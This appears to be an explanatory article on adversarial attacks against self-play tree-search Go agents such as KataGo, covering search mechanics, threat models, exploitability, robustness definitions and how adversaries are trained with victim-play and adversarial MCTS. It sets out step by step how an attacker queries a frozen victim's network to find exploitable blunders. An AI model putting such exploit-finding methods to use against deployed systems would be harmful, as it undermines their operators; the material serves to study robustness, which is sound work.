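# Adversarial attacks on game-playing agents trained by self-play tree search

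## How do these agents learn and choose their moves?

AlphaZero-style agents are programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves. Each one combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a tree search, which uses those evaluations to look ahead. The first in this line was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the champion Ke Jie in 2017. Experts had thought such strength was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), started with only the rules and reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

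Most research on attacking such agents concerns KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu built based on AlphaZero's design. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to human amateurs. Researchers call the agent under attack the victim and the opponent built to beat it the adversary.

### The Go that matters here

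In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board, even if it has fifty stones.

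A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead once living enemy stones surround it, even if it is still on the board. Programmers also use the stricter term "pass-alive" for a group that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. In 1976, David Benson published an algorithm that checks for this.

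In Go, the two players could sometimes capture and recapture a single stone forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a recapture that would restore the position before the opponent's last move. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that positional superko compares only the stones on the board, while situational superko also considers whose turn it is.

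A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Programs commonly score the finished game by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out on his page *The game of Go*. A player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths through empty points lead only to her stones. White receives a few extra points (komi) for moving second, and a half point in the komi prevents ties.

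After two passes, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp's page allows such an agreement as a shortcut, but programs in automated games count the board as it stands. Suppose White has walled off a corner of sixty points with one dead black stone inside it. Humans would remove the stone and give White all sixty points. Under a literal Tromp-Taylor count, the stone stays, and White gets nothing for the empty points around it because they reach both colours. To score the whole corner, White has to capture the stone before passing.

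KataGo's version of the rules relaxes this slightly by not requiring players to capture enemy stones in "pass-alive territory". This exception applies only where pass-alive groups border the area on all sides and touch every point in it, or all but one, so a large, open corner does not qualify.

### One step of the search

The network takes a position as input. Its policy head gives a probability to every possible next move, which in Go means 361 points and the pass, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. AlphaZero and KataGo run a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of simply playing the move that the policy head rates highest. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

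In each step, the program starts at the root, which is the current position on the board, and picks one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it and stores both outputs. It then updates the averages of every position along the path.

The rule for picking moves on the way down decides where the effort goes. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, when the searching player is to move at a position x, the walk goes to the child c (a position one legal move away) with the largest

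V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over c and all positions below it in the tree, and π(c) is the policy head's probability for the move to c. S is the number of positions in a subtree, including the one at its top. The constant α weights the second term against the first; *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, set it to 1.1. When the opponent is to move, the walk subtracts the second term and takes the smallest result, because a higher V is better for the searching player.

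So the first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy head likes and the search has so far neglected. Take an invented case with α = 1 and S(x) = 101, so that the square root is 10, and measure value as a winning chance between 0 and 1. One move has V = 0.60, π = 0.5 and S = 60:

0.60 + 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.682

Another has V = 0.50, π = 0.05 and S = 2:

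0.50 + 0.05 × 10 / 3 = 0.667

Assuming all other moves score lower, the search picks the first move. Each visit to the first move shrinks its bonus, while the second move's bonus grows slowly with the square root of the total visit count. If the two moves' averages did not change, the search would visit the first move ten more times before visiting the second.

The policy head can therefore keep a good reply out of the search tree for a very long time by giving it a very low probability. Suppose a move has a probability of only 0.001, and the search, which has not yet tried it, provisionally values it at 0.50. To compete with a move worth 0.60, it needs a bonus above 0.10. The square root of the position's visit count must then exceed 100, which takes more than 10,000 visits.

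These agents score a move by averaging the network's evaluations of the positions searched below it. Traditional chess programs instead compute a minimax value, which assumes the best move for each side at every turn. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest error in a subtree up to its root, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average. However, errors cancel only when some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges all the positions below a move in the same way, the average will be just as wrong.

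### From visit counts to a move

When the search stops, the program picks a move with probability proportional to S(c)^(1/τ), where S(c) is the number of times it explored move c from the root and τ is a "temperature". In the case above, the first move has 60 visits and the second has 2. The odds favor the first move by 30 to 1 at τ = 1 and by 900 to 1 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move. AlphaZero sampled in proportion to the counts during training, to add variety, and played the most visited move in matches.

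The value estimate affects this last choice only indirectly, through the visit counts. A move collects many visits only if its average value stays high as the tree below it grows.

An agent's visits are the number of search steps it spends on one move, the usual measure of how hard it searches. (Some papers write "playouts" or "simulations" for nearly the same thing.) With one visit, the agent plays from the network without search.

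### Learning from self-play

A network with random weights gives the search no useful guidance. Training improves the network and the search together. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move (800 steps per search in AlphaZero). For each position, it records the share of search visits that each move received. When the game ends, it scores the final board and uses the result as the value target for every position in the game.

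The policy head then learns to reproduce the visit shares, and the value head learns to predict the result. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ q(m) log π(m) + k‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the value head's estimate of it. The sum runs over the moves m, with q(m) the share of visits and π(m) the policy head's probability. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large. (The symbols differ slightly from those in the original.)

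The loop makes progress because the search usually improves on the policy alone. For example, the policy head might give a move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that the move works and spends 40 per cent of its visits on it. Training then pulls the policy towards 40 per cent, and the next search starts from the improved policy. The program also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root so that unlikely moves don't drop out altogether. In KataGo the noise has a weight of one quarter.

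AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games. It then won 60 of 100 games against a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Nearly all the training positions come from games between two copies of one network. If those games never reach a certain kind of position, the value head gets no results from it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) raises this problem for a simpler method that learns values without tree search during training. Too narrow a range of training positions can miss strategically important ones. The method stayed competitive with AlphaZero's in small games such as Connect Four, so training a strong player doesn't always require tree search. The same concern about coverage applies to any agent that generates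 its own data.

### KataGo

Wu designed KataGo to get the same result with far less computation. His main run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 processors and produced 4.2 million games. The final network beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about fifty times as much computation. Wu published the code and the trained networks, and the project has continued to release checkpoints, copies of the network saved at successive points in training. Anyone can download the checkpoint from a particular date and play against it without limit.

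Wu also gave the network extra outputs that predict the opponent's next move, the final score and who will own each point of the board at the end. A win or loss provides only one bit of information about a whole game, while an ownership target identifies the regions the network misjudged. Removing the ownership and score targets slowed learning by a factor of about 1.65 in Wu's tests. The predicted score also affects play, because Wu's appendix shows that the search maximises the sum of a term for winning and a smaller term for the predicted margin. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the extra outputs as training aids that play no part in actual games.

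KataGo also receives some Go knowledge in its input, which marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, moves that superko forbids, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a sequence of forced moves. The network has to compute larger liberty counts itself. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so Wu added layers that pass board-wide averages and maxima back to every point.

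To save computation, KataGo searches fully on only a quarter of its moves in self-play and records only those for training. The main run used 600 steps for a full search at first and 1,000 later. Wu also varied the komi, board size and rules on superko and suicide from game to game, and the network receives the rules in force as input. In 5 per cent of games Black gets free moves at the start, and another 5 per cent branch off into unusual openings. These variations produce a wider range of positions than plain self-play would, though the same network still chooses nearly all the moves.

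The 2022 KataGo network that attackers first targeted (*Latest* in the 2023 paper, *base-victim* in later work) has 40 blocks of layers, compared with 20 in Wu's original, and volunteers' computers generated much of its training data. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 processor). Training the original took 513. They based the estimate on a documented earlier run of 6,730 GPU-days, which they scaled up because the 2022 network had learned from about 2.4 times as much data. The estimate is a lower bound because, they argue, the later data took more computing time per position.

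### How strong is it against humans?

An attack beats a superhuman agent only if the victim was superhuman with the number of search visits it was given. Wang and colleagues estimated the 2022 network's strength indirectly, starting with play without search.

One indication of the program's strength is that a slightly earlier checkpoint, playing without search on the online Go server KGS, ranked among humans who are roughly in Europe's top hundred. The authors distrust such rankings. People play less carefully online than in tournaments, which makes the program look stronger than it is. But some humans cheat by using programs, and a human can replay a fixed bot until they find a weakness, both of which make the program look weaker than it is.

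Wang and colleagues' second estimate chains together comparisons on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. It starts from ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 visits a move and won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They took this to mean a lead of at least 400 points over the best human, rated 3845, and so a rating of at least 4245. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, and Wu's original KataGo was at least as strong as that version. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a checkpoint that was comparable to the original KataGo and used 1,600 visits a move, which puts the network about 823 points behind. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834 points. Subtracting both gaps from the rating of ELF's final version leaves about 2738, the level of a weak professional. Elsewhere in the paper, they call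 the network without search competitive with top professionals, but a gap of 1,100 points to the best player does not support that.

In the same estimate, search raises the 2022 network's rating to about 3063 with 8 visits, which is within the world's top 500, and to 4500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human. Wang and colleagues put the start of superhuman play at about 128 visits. Ratings rise only roughly with the logarithm of the visits. Their figures imply that each doubling adds about 110 points up to 8 visits and about 240 points from 8 to 512.

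These numbers are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83 per cent, as the authors note, which would lower the whole chain of ratings. The chain also assumes that Elo differences add up: if A is 800 points above B and B is 800 above C, then A must be 1,600 above C. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs violates this assumption. Boige and colleagues point out that an Elo rating measures strength only relative to a particular set of opponents. In small games they could check each move against a perfect solver, but no such solver exists for Go on a full board.

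Tseng and colleagues set a lower superhuman threshold, 64 visits, for the KataGo network from the end of 2023. Whether a victim with between 64 and 128 visits counts as superhuman therefore depends on the network and the paper. The difference doesn't matter for a victim with 8 visits, which plays like a good professional at best, or for one with 4,096 visits, which is far stronger than any human by either standard.

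## What can the attacker see and do, and what counts as success?

Wang and colleagues attack KataGo under a set of conditions that security researchers call a threat model. The game has two players and is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker controls one side and must win by ordinary play, using only legal stone placements and passes. The victim plays the other side with a policy that stays fixed while the attacker trains against it. A threat model must also specify what the attacker can find out about the victim, and published attacks differ considerably on this point.

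### Origins in simulated robots

Most earlier attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) altered what the agent observes, for example by adding faint noise to an image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that real attackers can rarely do this. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot change individual pixels in its camera image. They asked whether an opponent could cause similar failures just by acting in the same environment as the victim.

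Fixing the victim makes this an easier problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Write T(s, a, v) for the state that follows s when the adversary does a and the victim does v. If the victim's policy never changes, v is a random draw that depends only on s, and the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's policy at s

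This leaves a single-player game, so the attacker can use standard reinforcement learning. She knows the rules T but not the victim's policy, so she has to learn how T′ behaves by playing. Gleave and colleagues defend assuming a fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining might introduce new faults.

"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested attacks on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker from self-play stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86 per cent. The adversary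 never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers masked the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a constant, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games. Against the ordinary blocker, masking raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent. So the adversary was winning because of what the runner saw. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of these games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

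The attack did not work everywhere. In sumo between humanoid robots, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did badly in sumo between four-legged robots. Victims observe 24 of the adversary's joint positions when it is a humanoid and 15 when it is a four-legged robot. The authors suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe, but two body types are weak evidence for a general rule.

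They also retrained the runner against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

These victims were weaker than humans at their tasks, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to rule out that explanation.

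### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

With white-box access, the attacker can read the victim's weights and internal activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With grey-box access, she can run the network on any position and read the output, but cannot see its weights or activations. With black-box access, she sees only the moves the victim plays. The robot attacks were black-box and allowed an unlimited number of games.

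Wang et al. and Tseng et al. assume grey-box access, although KataGo's weights are public and they could have used white-box methods. Because of this restriction, the original adversaries started from random weights instead of a copy of the victim's.

The main attack uses adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), in which the victim's network predicts the victim's replies. The next section explains its variants, and the table lists what each one needs from the victim.

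| Attack | Needed in training | Needed in live games |
|---|---|---|
| Robot adversaries of Gleave and colleagues | Games against the victim | Nothing beyond the game itself |
| A-MCTS, sampling replies from the victim's policy head (the main attack) | Games and network queries | Network queries |
| The same, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Games and up to eight times as many queries | Up to eight times as many queries |
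| A-MCTS, rerunning the victim's whole search | Games, network queries and the victim's search settings | Network queries and search settings |
| A-MCTS with a model of the victim, copied from its network and then tuned (proposed only) | Games and the victim's weights | Nothing: the attacker queries her own model |
| The same, with a model that starts from random weights (proposed only) | A very large number of games | Nothing: the attacker queries her own model |
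| An adversary trained with the main attack that plays without search | Games and network queries | Nothing |
| An adversary carried over to an unseen program | Games and queries with a different program | Queries to that different program |
| A human who copies the attack | Records of the adversary's games | Nothing |

The main attack needs access to the victim's network during the match as well as in training. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it runs the victim's policy head on that position and samples a reply from the output. At the usual 600 visits per move, the adversary can query the network hundreds of times before placing each stone. This is like a human player being able to find out, mid-game, how her opponent would instinctively answer any move she is considering.

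Tseng and colleagues report an adversary that won 81 per cent of its games against a specially hardened KataGo network from January 2024 and still won 13 per cent when it played without search. This drop overstates how much querying the victim helps, because playing without search also removes the adversary's ability to look ahead.

The training method also needs weaker versions of the victim, which the usual definition of grey-box access does not include. An adversary starting from random weights would lose every game to a strong victim and learn little, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs against a series of older, weaker KataGo checkpoints and then raised the victim's visits step by step. They could do this because KataGo's old checkpoints are public and its users can choose the number of visits. An attacker who can query only the final network would need another way to start training.

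### Which programs give this access?

Open-source programs such as KataGo give the attacker all of this access. For commercial programs, access depends on the product. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker has grey-box access whenever she can run a copy of the victim, even a purchased one. But a program that displays only its chosen move, or a rounded winning chance, would not reveal the policy head's probabilities, which the main attack samples from, so its buyer would have black-box access with unlimited games.

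An attacker has even less access to a program on someone else's server. She sees its moves but may not know how many visits it uses, and the operator can limit the number of games. If the server runs a public network, though, she can download it and prepare at home. For example, Wang and colleagues note that human players can study the KataGo bots on KGS with full access to their code and weights. If the system is closed, the attacker can train on an open program and hope that the closed one has the same weakness, a possibility that a later section discusses.

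All of this assumes that the victim stays the same. An adversary learns to exploit the weaknesses of one checkpoint, and the next may not share them. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the 2022 network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained against, even though the 2022 network is the stronger player. In another run, an adversary that tricks its victim into passing too early kept beating the 2022 network while its win rate against the older checkpoint fell to about 22 per cent. The cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group, transferred better. An adversary that learned it against the 2022 network also beat the older checkpoint, though not a much earlier one.

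An operator who replaces the network may therefore weaken an attack without knowing that it exists. The attacker can then keep training against the new version, as long as she has access to it and it stays fixed long enough. If the victim kept learning during the attack, its replies would no longer depend on the position alone, so the attacker could not treat it as a fixed part of the environment. Tseng and colleagues list such defences as future work.

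### Attacks that change the position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, instead let the attacker alter the board position. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a lone stone deep inside enemy territory. They checked whether the program made a mistake it had not made before.

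To automate this, they used a 40-block KataGo network with 800 visits, which they call the examiner, to determine which changes make no difference. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the winning chance in position s. A stone is "meaningless" if adding it, without changing whose turn it is, changes V by no more than 0.1. The altered position must also have the same player to move and a value within 0.1 of the original.

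An attack can cause two kinds of failure. A value attack succeeds if the program's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original position but at least 0.5 off on the altered one. A policy attack succeeds if the program's move lowers its winning chance by at most 0.15 in the original position but by at least 0.5 in the altered one. The original move must also remain good after the change, and the new move must already have been bad before it. These conditions make it easier for a human to check that the added stones did not justify the new move.

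In one example, Black can capture a large white group by playing at the edge of the board. After the researchers add two stray stones, KataGo with 50 visits saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live.

Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to search with 800 visits each. The algorithm first runs the target network, which takes little compute, and uses the examiner to check an altered position only if the network's output has changed enough that the attack could succeed. This removes more than 99 per cent of the candidates.

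Against networks playing without search, the attack almost always found something. With up to two added stones, the policy attack succeeded on 92 to 97 per cent of games for each of four programs (KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI). Search helped once there was enough of it. On 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, the policy attack on KataGo succeeded every time at up to 25 visits and on 68 per cent of games, or 13 of them, at 50 visits. With a single added stone, the rate at 50 visits was 21 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 58 per cent for losing moves at 50 visits, but in the results that is the figure for the value attack.)

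Lan and colleagues also showed 100 examples to three amateur players. In 90 per cent of cases, the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every mistake made by a network without search, but only 70 per cent of the mistakes made by programs that searched. The method also found policy mistakes in 10 of 20 games of NoGo, a small game in which capturing is illegal.

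This may be weak evidence about superhuman play. Lan and colleagues consider 50 visits enough to make the best programs superhuman, but the rating estimates in the previous section put the threshold for the 2022 KataGo network at about 128.

Wang and colleagues' more basic objection is that one of the two added stones belongs to the victim, and an attacker who can choose her opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign or play the worst move on the board. They add that the altered input is unrealistic, because KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and this history now implies that KataGo just chose to play a pointless stone.

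Lan and colleagues' own results give some support to the point about history. They found that many policy attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. Most of the two-stone attacks still worked, so the false history explains only part of the effect.

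They also accept that they cannot steer a program into these positions through play. Their method finds positions that a strong program misjudges, which helps test how well the program generalises, but it does not show that an opponent could reach those positions in a game.

They have their own objection to the first attack from Wang and colleagues, which gets KataGo to pass too early. They argue that it wins only because of how Tromp-Taylor scoring treats dead stones, and that human players would have given KataGo the game. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing under the rules it had trained on. Whether an attack counts as a win can therefore depend on the scoring rules, though this dispute does not apply to the later cyclic attack, which captures KataGo's stones on the board.

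### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists have a standard measure of how badly an agent can lose. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it in three steps. Let v(π, σ) be the expected result for an agent with policy π against an opponent with policy σ. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opponent that makes this result as low as possible. The game's minimax value v* is what a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. Then

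exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

averaged over the two seats, which in Go are Black and White. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Komi that includes a half point rules out ties, so the same colour always wins under perfect play, and v* averages 0.5 over the two colours. If an adversary plays each colour equally often and wins 97 per cent of its games, the victim's average result is 0.03. The victim's exploitability is then at least 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

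The figure is only a lower bound because the trained adversary may not be the best response, and another opponent could win more often. By definition, b(π) is the worst result any opponent can inflict on the victim. Finding it exactly would require searching the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points.

Gleave and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their robots. The runner did worse against the adversary than against its self-play partner, so the runner and that partner could not have been in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

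In small games, researchers can compare such a bound with the exact value. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents using a tree search much like A-MCTS, with access to the victim's policy, and compared their results with those of exact best responses. Against a player who moves at random, a neural-network version achieved 86 per cent of the exact value in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and 94 per cent in Liar's Dice. In a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, it achieved 99 per cent against a random player and 69 per cent against one that always calls.

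A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit a replica of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps but not one trained for 100,000 or more. They attribute the failure to the attacker never winning a game, which left it nothing to learn from, and they don't conclude that the longer-trained version was safe.

Exploitability has another weakness as a measure of strength. As they point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to a best response. Nobody can play Go perfectly, so Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots and set out to learn how hard it would be to find one.

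### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

A high win rate doesn't show that an opponent is exploiting a weakness, since the opponent might be the better player. In Tseng and colleagues' results, the undefended 2022 KataGo network beat the hardened network from January 2024 in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits. The 2022 network won more often because hardening had made the later network more resistant to known attacks at the expense of some general strength.

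To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues look for non-transitive results. Their adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the amateurs beat the adversary. A generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too.

Wang and colleagues also limit the adversary's computation. Without a limit, someone could beat KataGo just by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search deeper. They therefore report the computation used for training and play alongside the win rate. Their adversaries normally use 600 visits a move, and the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train.

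Neither test is enough on its own. If someone invented a more efficient training method and produced a player stronger than KataGo with a fraction of the computation, Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack, however useful it might be. And if an adversary takes far more computation than its victim, we learn little about how easily others could find the same weakness.

The adversary's compute share also depends on the estimate of the victim's training compute. Wang and colleagues put the cyclic adversary at 14 per cent of the victim's compute, using a lower bound of 15,881 GPU-days for the 2022 network. Tseng and colleagues put the same adversary at 10 per cent because they use a newer estimate of 21,681 GPU-days.

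Counting reused work makes a larger difference to the attacker's compute total. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against their own small Go network, which had taken 563 GPU-days to train. They started from the existing cyclic adversary. The extra training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73 per cent of the victim's compute, but including the cyclic adversary's whole training history raises the total to 467 per cent. An attacker who can download the old adversary needs only the extra training.

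### Three definitions of robustness

No practical Go program can be perfect, so Tseng and colleagues propose three weaker standards, which they also meant to apply to other AI agents.

A system is human-robust if it never fails where an ordinarily skilled human would have done better. The test for this uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who may hand some of the system's decisions to a human. The system fails if the observer can find moments at which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. In Go, a substantially better outcome means a win instead of a loss.

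The observer chooses when the human steps in, because a human choosing during the game would need to foresee the system's blunders or outplay a superhuman program for the whole game, and one choosing in hindsight would already know how the blunder turned out. The condition that she acts intentionally excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but happens to block certain attacks, and the beginners lose this protection as they improve.

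The standard is relative to a set of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues define as those that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and that have grey-box access during both training and play. None of the KataGo networks they tested meets this standard. An amateur could counter the cyclic attacks by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

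Training-compute robustness measures how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary. For an agent with a fixed amount of search per move, p-level robustness is the least computation that can train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of games, where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the agent. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this number, since another attack might need less computation. The cyclic adversary wins 97 per cent of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits and took about a tenth as much computation to train as that network, so the network's 3-per-cent-level robustness is at most that amount.

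An attacker never needs more compute to reach a 50 per cent win rate than was used to train the agent, because an identical copy wins half the games. With white-box access, the attacker can copy the weights without any training, so robustness at this level is zero for every agent, however good. This is one reason to require win rates well above 50 per cent.

Inference-compute robustness concerns whether an agent can correct its mistakes by searching longer. Tseng and colleagues define it as the rate at which the agent's win rate against an adversary rises as the agent gets more computation per move. With several adversaries, they use the slowest rise. For comparison, they have the agent play a copy of itself, increasing the agent's search budget but keeping the copy's fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the agent lacks this robustness.

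An agent can do well by one of the three standards and badly by another. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against defended KataGo networks, and some of these adversaries lost most of their effect when the victim searched more, so the networks were fairly inference-compute-robust against them. But these adversaries took little compute to train, and they won through blunders that an amateur would have avoided.

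## How does an attacker train against a victim and predict its moves?

The attack on KataGo reuses most of KataGo's training program. Wang and colleagues kept the two-headed network, the tree search, and the cycle of playing games and learning from them. They changed who plays the games and how the search predicts the opponent's replies.

### Victim-play

In self-play, one network moves for both sides, and the program can learn from every position. In victim-play, the adversary plays one side and a frozen victim plays the other. Training repeats four steps:

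1. On its own turns, the adversary runs a tree search, normally with 600 visits, and picks a move from the visit counts.
2. On the other turns, the victim chooses its move as it would in any game, with a number of visits that the attacker sets.
3. When the game ends, the program stores a training example for each of the adversary's turns: the position, the share of visits each move received and the result. It stores nothing from the victim's turns.
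4. The program adjusts the adversary's network to fit these examples and starts new games. The victim's network does not change.

The third step matters because a policy head learns to copy the moves in its training data. If the adversary also trained on the victim's turns, it would learn to play like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues wanted it to exploit KataGo.

In self-play, the value head learns how often a position leads to a win between two equally strong players, whereas in victim-play it learns how often the adversary wins from that position against this particular victim. A position that any competent opponent would win can therefore have a value of 0.95 for the adversary if the victim reliably makes a mistake there. In 250 games against the 2022 network playing without search, the first adversary's value head predicted a win rate of 98.6 per cent, and the actual rate was 98.8 per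 cent.

Wang and colleagues turned off several features of KataGo's training, such as random komi and handicap games, that make KataGo a good teaching tool but matter little to an attack. They kept its mix of board sizes, from 7 by 7 upwards, so only 35 per cent of the adversary's training games were played on a 19 by 19 board.

### Searching with the victim's replies

An ordinary tree search would predict the victim's moves badly. It predicts the opponent's moves with the searching player's own network, favouring the reply that looks worst for the searching player. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same network, but the adversary's network plays very differently from the victim, KataGo.

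Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) chooses moves differently for the two players as it walks down the search tree. When the adversary is to move, it follows the usual selection rule, using the adversary's own network. When the victim is to move, it runs the victim's network and samples a move from its policy head instead of searching for the best reply. If the policy head gives one move a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, about 70% of walks through that position continue with the first move and 20% with the second.

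A-MCTS also changes how the search counts positions. Each position in the tree gets a weight w:

- w = 1 if the adversary is to move
- w = 1 if the game is over
- w = 0 if the victim is to move and the game is not over

In the selection rule, the size S of a subtree becomes the sum of its weights, and the average value V becomes a weighted average. The final choice of move also uses the weighted counts.

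Wang and colleagues don't explain the zero weight, but the reason may be that the adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move, which makes its value estimates for the victim's turns unreliable. Suppose the subtree below a move holds two positions with the adversary to move, valued at 0.9 and 0.8, and two with the victim to move, valued at 0.3 and 0.4. A plain average gives 0.6. Giving the victim's turns zero weight leaves only the first two values, which average 0.85. A finished game keeps its full weight regardless of who would have moved next, because its value comes from the rules rather than the network.

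### A worked example

Suppose the adversary considers a move that sets a trap. The victim's policy head gives a probability of 0.9 to a blunder, after which the adversary wins 95 per cent of the time. It gives 0.1 to the refutation, after which the adversary wins 2 per cent of the time.

An ordinary search assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply. As the tree grows, it spends more and more of its visits on the refutation, so the value of the trap falls towards 0.02 and the search gives up on the move. A-MCTS samples the replies as often as the victim would play them, so its average settles near

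0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857

If the best quiet move is worth 0.5, the adversary sets the trap, which has an estimated value of 0.857. After 60 walks through the trap, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.036, which is small compared with the difference between the two values.

Now let the victim search before it moves. The policy head is only the starting point of a search, which can shift many visits to a move that the head rated as unlikely. Say the searching victim finds the refutation 60 per cent of the time. The true value of the trap is then

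0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.392

The adversary still computes 0.857 because it samples from the policy head, so it sets the trap even though the quiet move would have been better. With these numbers, the trap is worth setting only if the victim refutes it less than about 48 per cent of the time.

So the sampled model tends to underestimate a victim that searches, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Training probably corrects part of the error. Victim-play games use the real victim with its search switched on, so the adversary's value head learns from what the victim actually did. If searching victims keep escaping a certain trap, the positions leading up to it lose value, even though the adversary's search still predicts the wrong reply.

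### Better predictions and what they cost

Wang and colleagues call the version just described A-MCTS-S, for "sample". They also tested two more accurate versions and proposed a third.

| Variant | How it predicts a reply | Cost of one prediction | Access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Samples from the victim's policy head | One run of the victim's network | Network queries |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Samples from the policy head averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to eight runs | Network queries |
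| A-MCTS-R | Runs the victim's own search on the position | As many runs as the victim has visits | Network queries and search settings |
| A-MCTS-VM (proposed only) | Samples from a second network trained to predict the victim's moves | One run, plus the cost of training the second network | The victim's weights, or a very large number of its games |

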